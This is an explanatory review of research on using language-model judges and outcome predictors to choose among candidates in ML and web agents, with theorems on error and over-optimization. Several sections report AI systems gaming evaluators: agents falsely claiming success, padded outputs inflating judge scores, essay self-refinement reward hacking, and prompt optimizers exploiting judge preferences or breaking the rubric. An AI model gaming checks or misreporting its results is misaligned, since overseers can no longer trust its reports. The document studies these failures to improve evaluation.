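Agents that write machine-learning programs improve them by running each version and measuring its performance, and a single run can take up to nine hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could pick the better of two programs without running either. They formed 18,438 pairs with known winners from 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks. The model read the task, both programs and a report on the data, then reasoned about how the programs would perform, named a winner and stated its confidence.

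This task is close to judging a plan alone, but Zheng and colleagues call the model an implicit world model because its reasoning can include a forecast.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right on 50.8%, so the models weren't relying on complexity alone. In a smaller test, DeepSeek's accuracy was 56.7% with only the task and the code, and 61.3% when the data report was added. A report about unrelated data gave almost no benefit. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, accuracy barely improved beyond 30 billion parameters.

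The judge found the best program less often when it had more candidates to choose from. It picked the best of three 43.4% of the time and the best of five 31.1% of the time, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. An agent normally runs its programs and scores them on validation data held back from training, but the program with the higher score did better on the final test in only 72.2% of pairs.

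Zheng and colleagues built this judge into an agent called ForeAgent. It writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs, acts on a comparison only if the judge's stated confidence is at least 0.7, and runs the top-ranked program. They tested it against AIDE, an agent that runs every candidate, on five scientific tasks. ForeAgent reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6% higher on average. A weak judge was useful here because ForeAgent ran the chosen program before building on it.

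### What a prediction can add to an ideal judge

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, start from ForeAgent and argue that an agent only needs to know which program will score higher, not how each program will run. They propose training a judge on the results of real runs to make this comparison directly.

Their main theorem makes precise the earlier point that a prediction adds no new evidence if the judge already has everything it is based on. Let X be the information available before anything runs, namely the task, the data report and the candidate programs. Let η_k(X) be the probability, given X, that candidate k would win if the agent ran them all. Let π_k(X) be the probability that a system which first predicts outcomes and then judges them will choose candidate k. Since the prediction comes only from X, perhaps with some random sampling, the system's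 chance of choosing the winner is a weighted average of the candidates' chances:

> chance of a correct choice = Σ π_k(X) · η_k(X) ≤ max η_k(X)

Suppose X implies that program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. An ideal judge would always choose A and be right with probability 0.7. A system whose simulations lead it to choose A 80% of the time is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. More simulation from the same X can't raise this probability above 0.7, because it is always a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3.

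The same argument holds for the expected score, although the candidate more likely to win can have the lower expected score. In Lee and colleagues' example, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins 51% of the time, but its expected score is only about 0.31.

The limit applies regardless of the model's size or how much it reasons, as long as the system gathers no new evidence. Training a candidate on a small part of the data would count as new evidence.

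However, the theorem compares predictions with an ideal judge, and no real network is ideal. A finite model may fail to work out what X implies, and predicting or reasoning step by step can help it do so. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek was right on 61.3% of pairs when it reasoned first and 55.9% when it answered immediately. A separate predictor can also contribute knowledge from its training that an ideal judge would already have but a general-purpose judge may lack.

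The theorem is therefore consistent with both the gains from predictions on shopping pages in 2024 and their small or absent effect in later studies. Lee and colleagues also prove that a direct judge can reproduce the decisions of any system that predicts and then judges, and that such a system can reproduce the decisions of any direct judge. The practical question is which kind a developer can bring closer to the ideal with the same resources.

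### How predictor error and judge error add up

A second theorem covers systems that score a predicted outcome. Suppose an outcome develops in H stages, such as preparing data, training and testing, and true values lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_sim be the predictor's largest error in a single stage, defined as the biggest gap between the probability it gives to any event and the real probability. Let ε_eval be the judge's largest error on any outcome. Then

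> | score − expected true value | ≤ min(1, H · ε_sim) + ε_eval

The predictor's error can grow with each stage, while the judge's error is added only once. If the predictor's error is at most ε_sim = 0.05 per stage and the judge's is at most ε_eval = 0.1, the score can be wrong by up to 0.15 after one stage, 0.25 after three and 0.6 after ten. An agent that takes the highest-scoring candidate can lose up to twice this bound, because it may overrate a bad candidate and underrate a good one. It loses nothing if the best candidate leads by more than twice the bound.

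The two terms correspond to the predictor error and judge error defined earlier. When the predictor is imperfect, the bound allows a larger total error over a longer horizon. This fits WebDreamer's decline beyond one step, although the bound doesn't show that larger error caused the decline.

This is a worst-case limit, so typical errors may be much smaller. It also becomes useless if the judge gives even one worthless outcome a perfect score, because ε_eval is then 1 and the bound allows any error. Language-model judges sometimes make this mistake, so their average error on the outcomes that come up in a search would be more informative, but the theorem does not cover it.

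Lee and colleagues also show how a predictor can systematically mislead an agent. In their example, each program produces eleven items, each recorded as 0 or 1, and only one of them determines the program's score. Program 1 succeeds on that item 80% of the time and program 2 succeeds 30% of the time, but the other ten items are usually 0 for program 1 and usually 1 for program 2. The predictor must assign the same probability to all eleven items from a program. The best fit is about 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so even a perfect judge reading these predictions always picks the worse program.

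A more flexible predictor would avoid this mistake by using separate probabilities. But training on real logs may still favor the same mistake, because many lines report progress and few report the final result. A predictor trained to reproduce the whole log is scored mostly on lines that don't affect the decision.

### A judge trained on real results

To test direct judging, Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' program pairs. It started from Kev-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that reads both programs once and returns a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning. Training took about four hours on eight processors. The test used 12,438 other pairs:

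| Method | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 53.1% |
| Kev-9B, before training | 54.5% |
| Jev, a general decision model | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |
| Running both and comparing validation scores | 72.2% |
| ForeCritic | 79.4% |

The comparison isn't perfectly even. The results for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and validation scores come from the full set of pairs, about two thirds of which are in the test set, while Qwen3.5-9B judged 9,879 of the test pairs. But its comparison with Kev-9B uses the same pairs and input, so the gain of 25 points comes from training on real results.

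Many programs appear in several pairs, so ForeCritic could have learned which individual programs were good. On the 501 pairs in which neither program appeared in its training data, ForeCritic was right 71.5% of the time and Kev-9B 48.1%. The gain from training was therefore almost as large on these pairs.

However, all 26 tasks were in the training data. A small test used programs for ten tasks from another collection, though one of those tasks was also in the training data. ForeCritic was correct in 70.3% of its judgments and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that ForeCritic can judge programs for new tasks is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

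ForeCritic's probabilities were also informative. When it gave one program at least a 90% chance of winning, which happened in 38% of pairs, it was right 95.2% of the time. Before training, Kev-9B's average confidence was 89%, but it was right on only 54.5% of pairs. An agent could use probabilities like ForeCritic's to decide which comparisons to settle by running the programs.

Lee and colleagues then put ForeCritic and Jev into three agents. In AIDE and a similar agent called ML-Master, the new judge replaced running programs during the search, so the agent ran only its final choice and any repairs to it. In ForeAgent, it replaced the original language-model judge. The table shows average scores and, in brackets, average time per task in seconds:

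| Agent | Original method | Jev | ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 (3,164) | 0.499 (738) | 0.599 (725) |
| ML-Master | 0.616 (3,711) | 0.484 (839) | 0.609 (497) |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 (4,111) | 0.472 (2,094) | 0.607 (884) |

With Jev, which was right on 56% of pairs, all three agents ended with lower average scores. With ForeCritic, two agents' average scores barely changed and ForeAgent's rose. All three were between 4.4 and 7.5 times faster. But each agent ran each of the ten tasks only once, and the average mixes different measures, including three tasks where a lower number is better. The results don't establish a minimum accuracy for the judge, and Lee and colleagues treat them as descriptive.

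A judge that is right on 56% of pairs still contains some information, as a simplified model in the same paper shows. Suppose true values and scores follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. The judge's accuracy on pairs is then

> p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and taking the highest-scoring of K candidates gives an average gain of ρ · σ · e_K over a random candidate. Here σ is the spread of true values and e_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.42 for eight draws. With eight candidates, a judge that is right 56% of the time gains about 0.27σ. The gain is about 0.50σ at 61.5% accuracy and 1.14σ at 79.4%.

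If this model is roughly right, Jev would beat a random choice. It probably lowered the agents' scores because it replaced better information, such as the results of real runs. Under the same model, adding candidates would not easily make up for a weak judge. A judge with 61.5% accuracy would need 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy choosing from eight. These numbers are only illustrative, because real values may not follow a normal distribution.

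### Agreement with people on finished tasks

Program pairs have measured scores, but for many computer tasks the best available standard is human judgment. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) provides more than 1,300 records of web agents at work. Experts labelled each for success, unintended side effects and unnecessary repetition. In tests of twelve language-model judges on these records, judges given simpler inputs could agree with the experts better than earlier methods did. The hand-written checks that many benchmarks use rejected many valid attempts, which made some agents look less successful than they were.

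Several studies compare newer judges with people. *OpenComputer* (2026) covers desktop software and *iOSWorld* (2026) covers phone tasks. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests agents that must both complete a task and support their answer with evidence. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) uses long tasks across several applications.

| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenComputer* | Whether each of 120 tasks succeeded | 79% |
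| *iOSWorld* | Whether a task succeeded, from the full record | 89% |
| *EVIDENT* | Which of four outcomes fits each of 126 records | 88–92% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether any of three attempts succeeded, for 80 tasks | 94% |

High agreement can partly reflect an uneven mix of cases. In the last study, people passed 25% of the tasks, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them 75% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this. It compares observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

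> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means it is perfect. The 94% in the last row corresponds to κ = 0.82, and the 89% for *iOSWorld* to κ = 0.77.

The human labels are also uncertain. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 records of phone agents, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels before they discussed their differences. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 records that *AgentRewardBench*'s annotators had marked as successful and rejected eight of them. In one of the eight, the task was to find an item pictured by a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen one pictured by a phone screenshot. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time may therefore agree with them about as often as they agree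 with one another.

These figures are close to the 90% that Chen and colleagues found tree search needs, but they measure an easier task. The judges saw what had actually happened, usually from beginning to end. A search also needs scores for unfinished work, on which people and judges agree less. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports lower agreement on the quality of an agent's process than on its final outcome. *EVIDENT* reports that judges rarely disagreed with people about whether a task had succeeded, but disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the answer.

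### Declaring success too early

Accepting unfinished work was the most common failure in the desktop study described earlier. One likely cause is that the judge sees too little of what happened. *iOSWorld* compared a judge that saw the full record with one that assessed individual steps. The step-by-step judge passed 188 requirements that people had marked as failed, compared with 79 for the full-record judge. A judge inside a tree search often has a similarly limited view, so its accuracy may be closer to that of the step-by-step judge.

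*OpenComputer* illustrates the same difficulty with applications such as the 3D editor Blender, where the screen may not show whether a task succeeded and the judge has to infer it. A program that inspected the application's internal state agreed with people on 113 of the 120 tasks, while the language model agreed on 95. The hand-written checks in *AgentRewardBench* were unreliable, however, which suggests that the quality of such checks varies greatly.

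An agent can also mislead a judge by claiming success at the end of a failed attempt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines such cases. A human annotator and GPT-5 separately classified 200 failed attempts as false claims of success, honest admissions of failure or unclear cases, and they agreed on 83.5% of them. A judge must decide both whether the closing message claims success and whether that claim is true.

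### Fluent but empty predictions

A prediction can sound reasonable without being informative. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In one version, a much larger model judged each prediction by comparing it with the real observation.

In one example, the real observation listed the objects on a countertop, including an apple, bread and several knives. The prediction was only that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents or mention anything special about it. The judge gave this a perfect score, although its instructions required all the important information to be present. A judge in a search has no real outcome to compare against, so vague predictions like this may be even harder for it to detect.

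The choice of reward had a large effect on the trained agent. The agent completed 13.0% of tasks before this training, and 32.6% after training with a numerical measure of similarity between the predicted and real text. It completed 14.5% after training with a judge that gave 0 or 1, and 3.6% after training with a judge that gave partial credit. The agent also fell to 2.9% when the researchers used the similarity measure but stopped filtering out easy examples, so poor judging doesn't explain every failure in these experiments. On a customer-service benchmark with a stronger starting model, judge-based training had little effect.

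Chen and colleagues found a related mistake on school mathematics problems. During iterative correction, CodeLlama-13B often didn't write a repaired program as instructed and added explanations and correction steps in ordinary language. The added text used words from the problem and raised the judge's score, even though the result couldn't run. With CodeLlama-13B as both proposer and judge, accuracy fell from 39.4% for its first answers to 10.2%. Adding a check that the program could run raised accuracy to 42.2%.

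### Order, length and the model's own text

When a judge compares two candidates, its answer can depend on which one comes first. Lee and colleagues had ForeCritic and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judge 91 pairs in both orders. ForeCritic chose the same program both times in 75.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek in 82.4%. ForeCritic was right more often but less consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Averaging ForeCritic's probabilities over the two orders didn't improve its accuracy in this small sample. Rating each outcome separately avoids this order effect but loses the benefits of direct comparison.

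The effect of length is harder to isolate because none of the experiments here changed length while keeping the content the same. CodeLlama's explanations made its answers longer, but they also repeated words from the problem, and either could have raised the scores. Zheng and colleagues' rule of picking the more complex program was right only about half the time, so a preference for elaborate programs would be a poor guide. In one case they examined, people favoured a complex neural network, while the model correctly chose a simpler method.

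A judge may also give higher scores to text written by the model it runs on. In many of the agents described here, one model proposes all the candidates, so their order doesn't change if the judge adds the same bonus to each. The bonus still matters if the search stops when a score passes a fixed threshold, or if the candidates come from different models.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested four models as judges of plans for household tasks, pairing each with four models that revised the plans. Three of the four judges had their best overall results when the same model also revised the plans. But the study measured how well judges found errors in sequences of actions that people had originally performed, so it didn't test whether they gave higher ratings to their own text.

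### Missed errors and false alarms

Two judges can have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. One misses real errors, and the other raises false alarms about good work. Hariharan and colleagues measured both on household plans with known mistakes:

| Judge | Share of errors found | Share of complaints that were right |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
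| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 had no false positives, but it missed about a third of the errors. All four judges sometimes missed inefficient actions whose effects appeared much later in the plan, or flagged useful preparation as a problem.

The judge in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* made the opposite kind of mistake, rejecting 5 of the 20 tasks that human graders had passed and passing none that they had failed. In *iOSWorld*, the full-record judge's errors were almost balanced, with 79 too lenient and 69 too strict.

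Whether wrongly rejecting a candidate is worse than wrongly accepting one depends on the search. If the judge rejects a good candidate, the agent may need more time to find another. If it accepts a bad one, the search may stop too early or the agent may take a harmful action.

How far a judge's acceptances can be trusted also depends on the share of candidates that would succeed. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful outcomes and 10% of failures. If half the candidates would succeed, 90% of those it accepts are successes, but if only one in ten would succeed, the figure falls to 50%. The mobile benchmark's labels are almost evenly divided between success and failure, so results on it could make a judge look more dependable than it would be on difficult tasks, where fewer candidates succeed.

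### One model in several roles

A separate judge can catch a mistake by the proposer or predictor, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Many agents use one model for several roles, as WebDreamer does with GPT-4o. ForeAgent writes programs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and judges them with the same model in reasoning mode. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used GPT-5-nano to plan, act, check intermediate goals and judge final success, although they also checked some of its judgments by hand.

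Suppose the same model proposes actions, predicts their outcomes and judges those predictions, and it wrongly treats clicking "Save" on a form as also submitting it. It proposes clicking "Save", predicts that the form will be submitted, and gives the action the highest score based on that prediction. The three answers are consistent, but they all depend on the same error.

Errors shared by the predictor and the judge could let many more wrong predictions through. Suppose the predictor is wrong in 20% of cases. A judge that errs independently and misses 20% of wrong predictions would accept a wrong prediction in 4% of all cases. That rises to 20% if the judge shares all the predictor's errors.

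Predictor and judge errors can add up. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.2. Lee and colleagues' bound allows for the worst case, in which the errors add fully. Using one model for both roles makes that case more likely.

Direct evidence on the size of this effect is limited. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiment, changing the judge from CodeLlama-13B to GPT-3.5 raised the accuracy of iterative correction from 10.2% to 37.0%. But GPT-3.5 was also the more accurate judge, and it often stopped the process before CodeLlama added its explanations. Sharing a model doesn't always hurt, since Hariharan and colleagues' judges did well when paired with themselves. But the original errors in that experiment came from people, so the judge was less likely to be wrong in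 the same way.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors, and two models can agree on a wrong answer. Their disagreements can still help people find doubtful cases. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet disagreed on 74 of 150 records when deciding whether a recorded result was right and, if not, what had gone wrong.

The results from *EVIDENT* suggest that judges often make the same errors. Its three judges matched human labels about 90% of the time and agreed with one another at a similar rate. If two judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, they would both be wrong in 1% of cases and agree in at most 82%. To agree 90% of the time, they must both be wrong in at least 5% of cases, which is at least half of each judge's apparent errors. In some of these cases, the human label may have been wrong instead.

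## What happens to the judge's mistakes when the search gets longer?

A longer search gives the agent more chances to find a very good candidate, but also more chances to find a bad one that the judge rates highly. The search picks whichever has the higher score. Whether the extra candidates improve or worsen the result depends on the size of the judge's errors and, in a long search, mostly on how often the judge makes a very large one.

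### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a judge is unbiased, so the average score it would give each candidate equals that candidate's true value. The winning candidate's score will still be too high on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

To see why, hold the candidates' true values fixed and let only the judge's errors vary. Call the candidate with the highest score w and the one with the highest true value b (they may be the same). The search picked w, so its score S_w is at least as high as S_b. The average of S_b is b's true value, V_b, because the judge is unbiased. No candidate has a higher true value than b, so

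> average S_w ≥ average S_b = V_b ≥ average V_w

The first inequality is strict whenever another candidate sometimes outscores b.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. If each score is the sum of a true value and an error, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 2.18 among 10 candidates and 4.58 among 1,000.

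Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. With normal distributions and means of 0, it reduces to

> expected true value of a candidate with score s = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

where Var(V) is the variance of the true values and Var(E) is the variance of the errors. Here the two variances are equal, so half the score is error. The best of 10 is worth 1.09, and the best of 1,000 is worth 2.29.

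The true value of the chosen candidate still more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 candidates, and in this model it never falls as the search gets longer. A perfect judge would get 1.54 from 10 candidates and 3.24 from 1,000, so this judge gets about 71% of the possible gain in both cases. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a fifth of the winning score is true value. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates then scores 7.25 but is worth 1.45, slightly less than a perfect judge would get from 10.

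In this model, the candidate with the highest score is still the best one to choose, even though its score is inflated. The inflation matters when the agent treats the score as an estimate, for instance to decide whether to stop searching or whether an order that can't be undone is worth the risk.

### Rare errors that beat everything else

Now suppose a different judge scores 999 candidates in 1,000 exactly right but gives the other one the highest possible score, even though its true value is 0, no better than the average candidate. The chance that a search with n candidates includes at least one of these overrated candidates is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The search picks an overrated candidate if there is one, and otherwise picks the best candidate available.

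The table compares this judge with the noisy judge from the previous example:

| Candidates | Noisy judge: winner's score | Noisy judge: winner's true value | Chance of a worthless top scorer | Judge with rare errors: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.3% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
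| 5,000 | 5.20 | 2.60 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

The judge with rare errors ranks about 99.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy judge, and it gives better results with up to 100 candidates. But with 1,000 candidates the noisy judge's choices are worth almost twice as much, and with 5,000 the judge with rare errors does barely better than picking at random. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will perform in a long search.

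Many judges use a scale with a maximum of 1, so good candidates can reach the top score too. The share of failures among the top scorers again depends on how many candidates succeed. If one candidate in 1,000 fails but gets a 1, the share is about 2% when one in 20 succeeds and 91% when only one in 10,000 does. A longer search makes the winner more likely to come from the top-scoring group without changing these shares, which helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones. Developers may be most tempted to extend the search on hard tasks, where short searches find nothing.

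### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about the difference between these two kinds of error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The results depend on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows.

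For example, suppose candidates' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the probability that the judge's error exceeds x is 1/x². The probability of a true value above 10 is about 1 in 10²³, while the probability of an error above 10 is 1 in 100. A candidate with a score of 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one that the judge has overrated. If the errors followed the same normal distribution as the true values, the most likely way to reach 10 would be a true value of 5 and an error of 5, so higher scores would still mean better candidates.

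The theorem for heavy-tailed errors describes an agent that picks at random among candidates whose score is above a threshold t. As t rises, the average true value of these candidates returns to the average for all candidates, so the agent gains nothing from being selective. This holds under four conditions:

- The error X and the true value V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having heavy tails. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it.
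- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) must approach 0 as t grows.

A second theorem covers errors with light tails. If Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0, as it does for normal errors, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. This again requires independence and a finite mean, and V must have no upper limit. Best-of-n differs slightly, but its winning score also rises with n, so it should behave similarly.

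Neither theorem applies directly to a judge that scores from 0 to 1. A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and if true values are on the same scale, they have an upper limit too. The closest equivalent to a heavy-tailed error is a rare worthless candidate that gets the top score. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. A judge might make its worst errors on one kind of candidate, and the outcome would then depend on how often the proposer suggests that kind.

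They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two *reward models*, which are language models trained to predict which answers people would prefer and to return a single number. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random text fragments were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million texts. A direct search for high-scoring text found only text with modest scores that the chatbot would almost never write.

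### Experiments with trained judges

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true value in a long search. Human ratings were too expensive, so they defined true value as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they ran best-of-n with a small model as the judge and checked the winners with the large one.

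As n grew, the winners' true value first rose and then fell, although the small model's scores kept rising. This formula fitted the results:

> true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β depend on the judge, and d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the agent's output from what the proposer would write without selection. The gain is largest when d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the formula using searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

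d grows very slowly, from 0.66 for three candidates to 1.18 for ten, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. If β is a fifth of α, the gain peaks at about 1,400 candidates, but three candidates achieve 46% of the peak gain and ten achieve 72%. At 60,000 candidates, the gain has fallen to 93% of its peak. With these constants, a developer loses little by stopping early, and continuing far past the peak uses a lot more computation to get a slightly worse result.

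Independent normal errors can't explain this decline, because under that model true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from its examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A longer search finds more of these answers, so the judge's errors get worse. Judges with more parameters or more training data led to higher true values, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

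Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of training data can support. In their model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The average gain can't exceed

> σ √( 2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} ),

where K is the KL divergence (d² in the earlier formula) and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. A longer search increases K. Once K is larger than the logarithm, the limit stops rising and only more data can raise it. Even then it rises slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

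The test used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the standard of true value, judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant, where M is the amount of data used to train the judge. This formula accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation between judges trained on different amounts of data, and it still held when noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest judge, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. A judge that relies on a prompt has no M for the user's goal, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how long such a judge can usefully guide a search.

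The judges in these two studies scored only finished answers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used judges to guide a search through unfinished solutions. Their program kept b partial solutions, wrote eight possible next steps for each, and continued from the b best. They compared this search with writing b complete solutions independently.

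They tested two kinds of trained judge, which they call verifiers. One estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the other predicts whether its steps are correct. The table shows how many percentage points guided search was ahead of or behind independent attempts on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, using DeepSeekMath 7B:

| Problems | Verifier of success chances, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions | Verifier of steps, 1 solution | Same, 32 solutions |
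|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search solved more problems than independent attempts when each method produced one solution, but fewer when each produced 32. Both methods improved as they produced more solutions, but independent attempts improved faster. The comparison also favored the search by giving it more computation, since it wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

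Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. In 77 to 89% of unsolved problems, the program had written partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer but had discarded all of them at some step. They then gave the verifier up to 256 candidates for the first step. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one usable candidate, but the verifier's success in keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Independent attempts avoid this problem because nothing discards them halfway.

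However, the comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, which suits tasks where a program can check the answers. An agent that has to act on a single solution without such a program still needs a judge to choose it, and the judge could choose badly among independent attempts too. The results show that pruning lost correct solutions, but not that an agent without a checker would do better by making independent attempts.

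### Experiments with prompted judges

There is less evidence about how prompted judges, such as WebDreamer's, behave in longer searches. In the two studies described here, a model repeatedly revises its work in response to the judge's feedback.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised 23 college application essays. A second copy of the same model scored each essay from 1 to 10 using a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the first copy then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three human raters per essay scored every version using the same rubric.

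With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the raters agreed on continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

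The inflated scores depended on the judge's context. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without the revision history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. These results fit better with an effect of the shared conversation on the judge than with Pan and colleagues' suggestion that the two copies of the model share weaknesses and move towards text that both overrate. If the essays had exploited such a weakness, the judge without the history should have overrated them too. The shared-conversation effect could also inflate scores in agents whose judge is given earlier attempts and feedback along with the predicted outcome.

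*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which rewriting an agent's prompt exploited the judge's preferences. Wahi ran optimizers that automatically rewrite an agent's prompt and keep changes that raise its measured results. The agent reviewed contracts and explained its findings, and a prompted judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects.

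A search can exploit any part of the process that turns an outcome into a score, not only the judge. In another of Wahi's examples, an optimizer meant to bring a judge's ratings closer to reference ratings replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the program recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best version.

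This is one practitioner's account, based on test sets of 9 to 100 cases and single runs with models from one family. It shows that such failures happen, but not how common they are. The searches were also short, with roughly five rounds each. An optimizer that sees why its earlier attempts failed can find a judge's preferences much faster than one that draws candidates at random, so the number of candidates doesn't reliably measure how strongly a search optimizes for the judge's score. People or models can also write text deliberately to raise that score, which would make overrated candidates more common than among ordinary proposals.

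### When the search exploits the predictor

The score of a predicted outcome also includes the predictor's error, and a search favours candidates whose predicted outcomes are too good. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies this in planners that score each plan by its predicted distance from a goal image, without a language model as a judge.

The main planner drew 300 sequences of actions at random, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, and drew the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan in a simulator. In the Wall task, an agent had to reach a goal in two rooms joined by a door. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking over the first 30 rounds, but the real distance began to grow after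 round 11.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to the simulator. On average, 85% did after 10 rounds but only 44% after 20, and the rest was predictor error. In the normal model, this share stays the same however long the search runs. Here it fell because later rounds drew candidates from near plans that the predictor already overrated.

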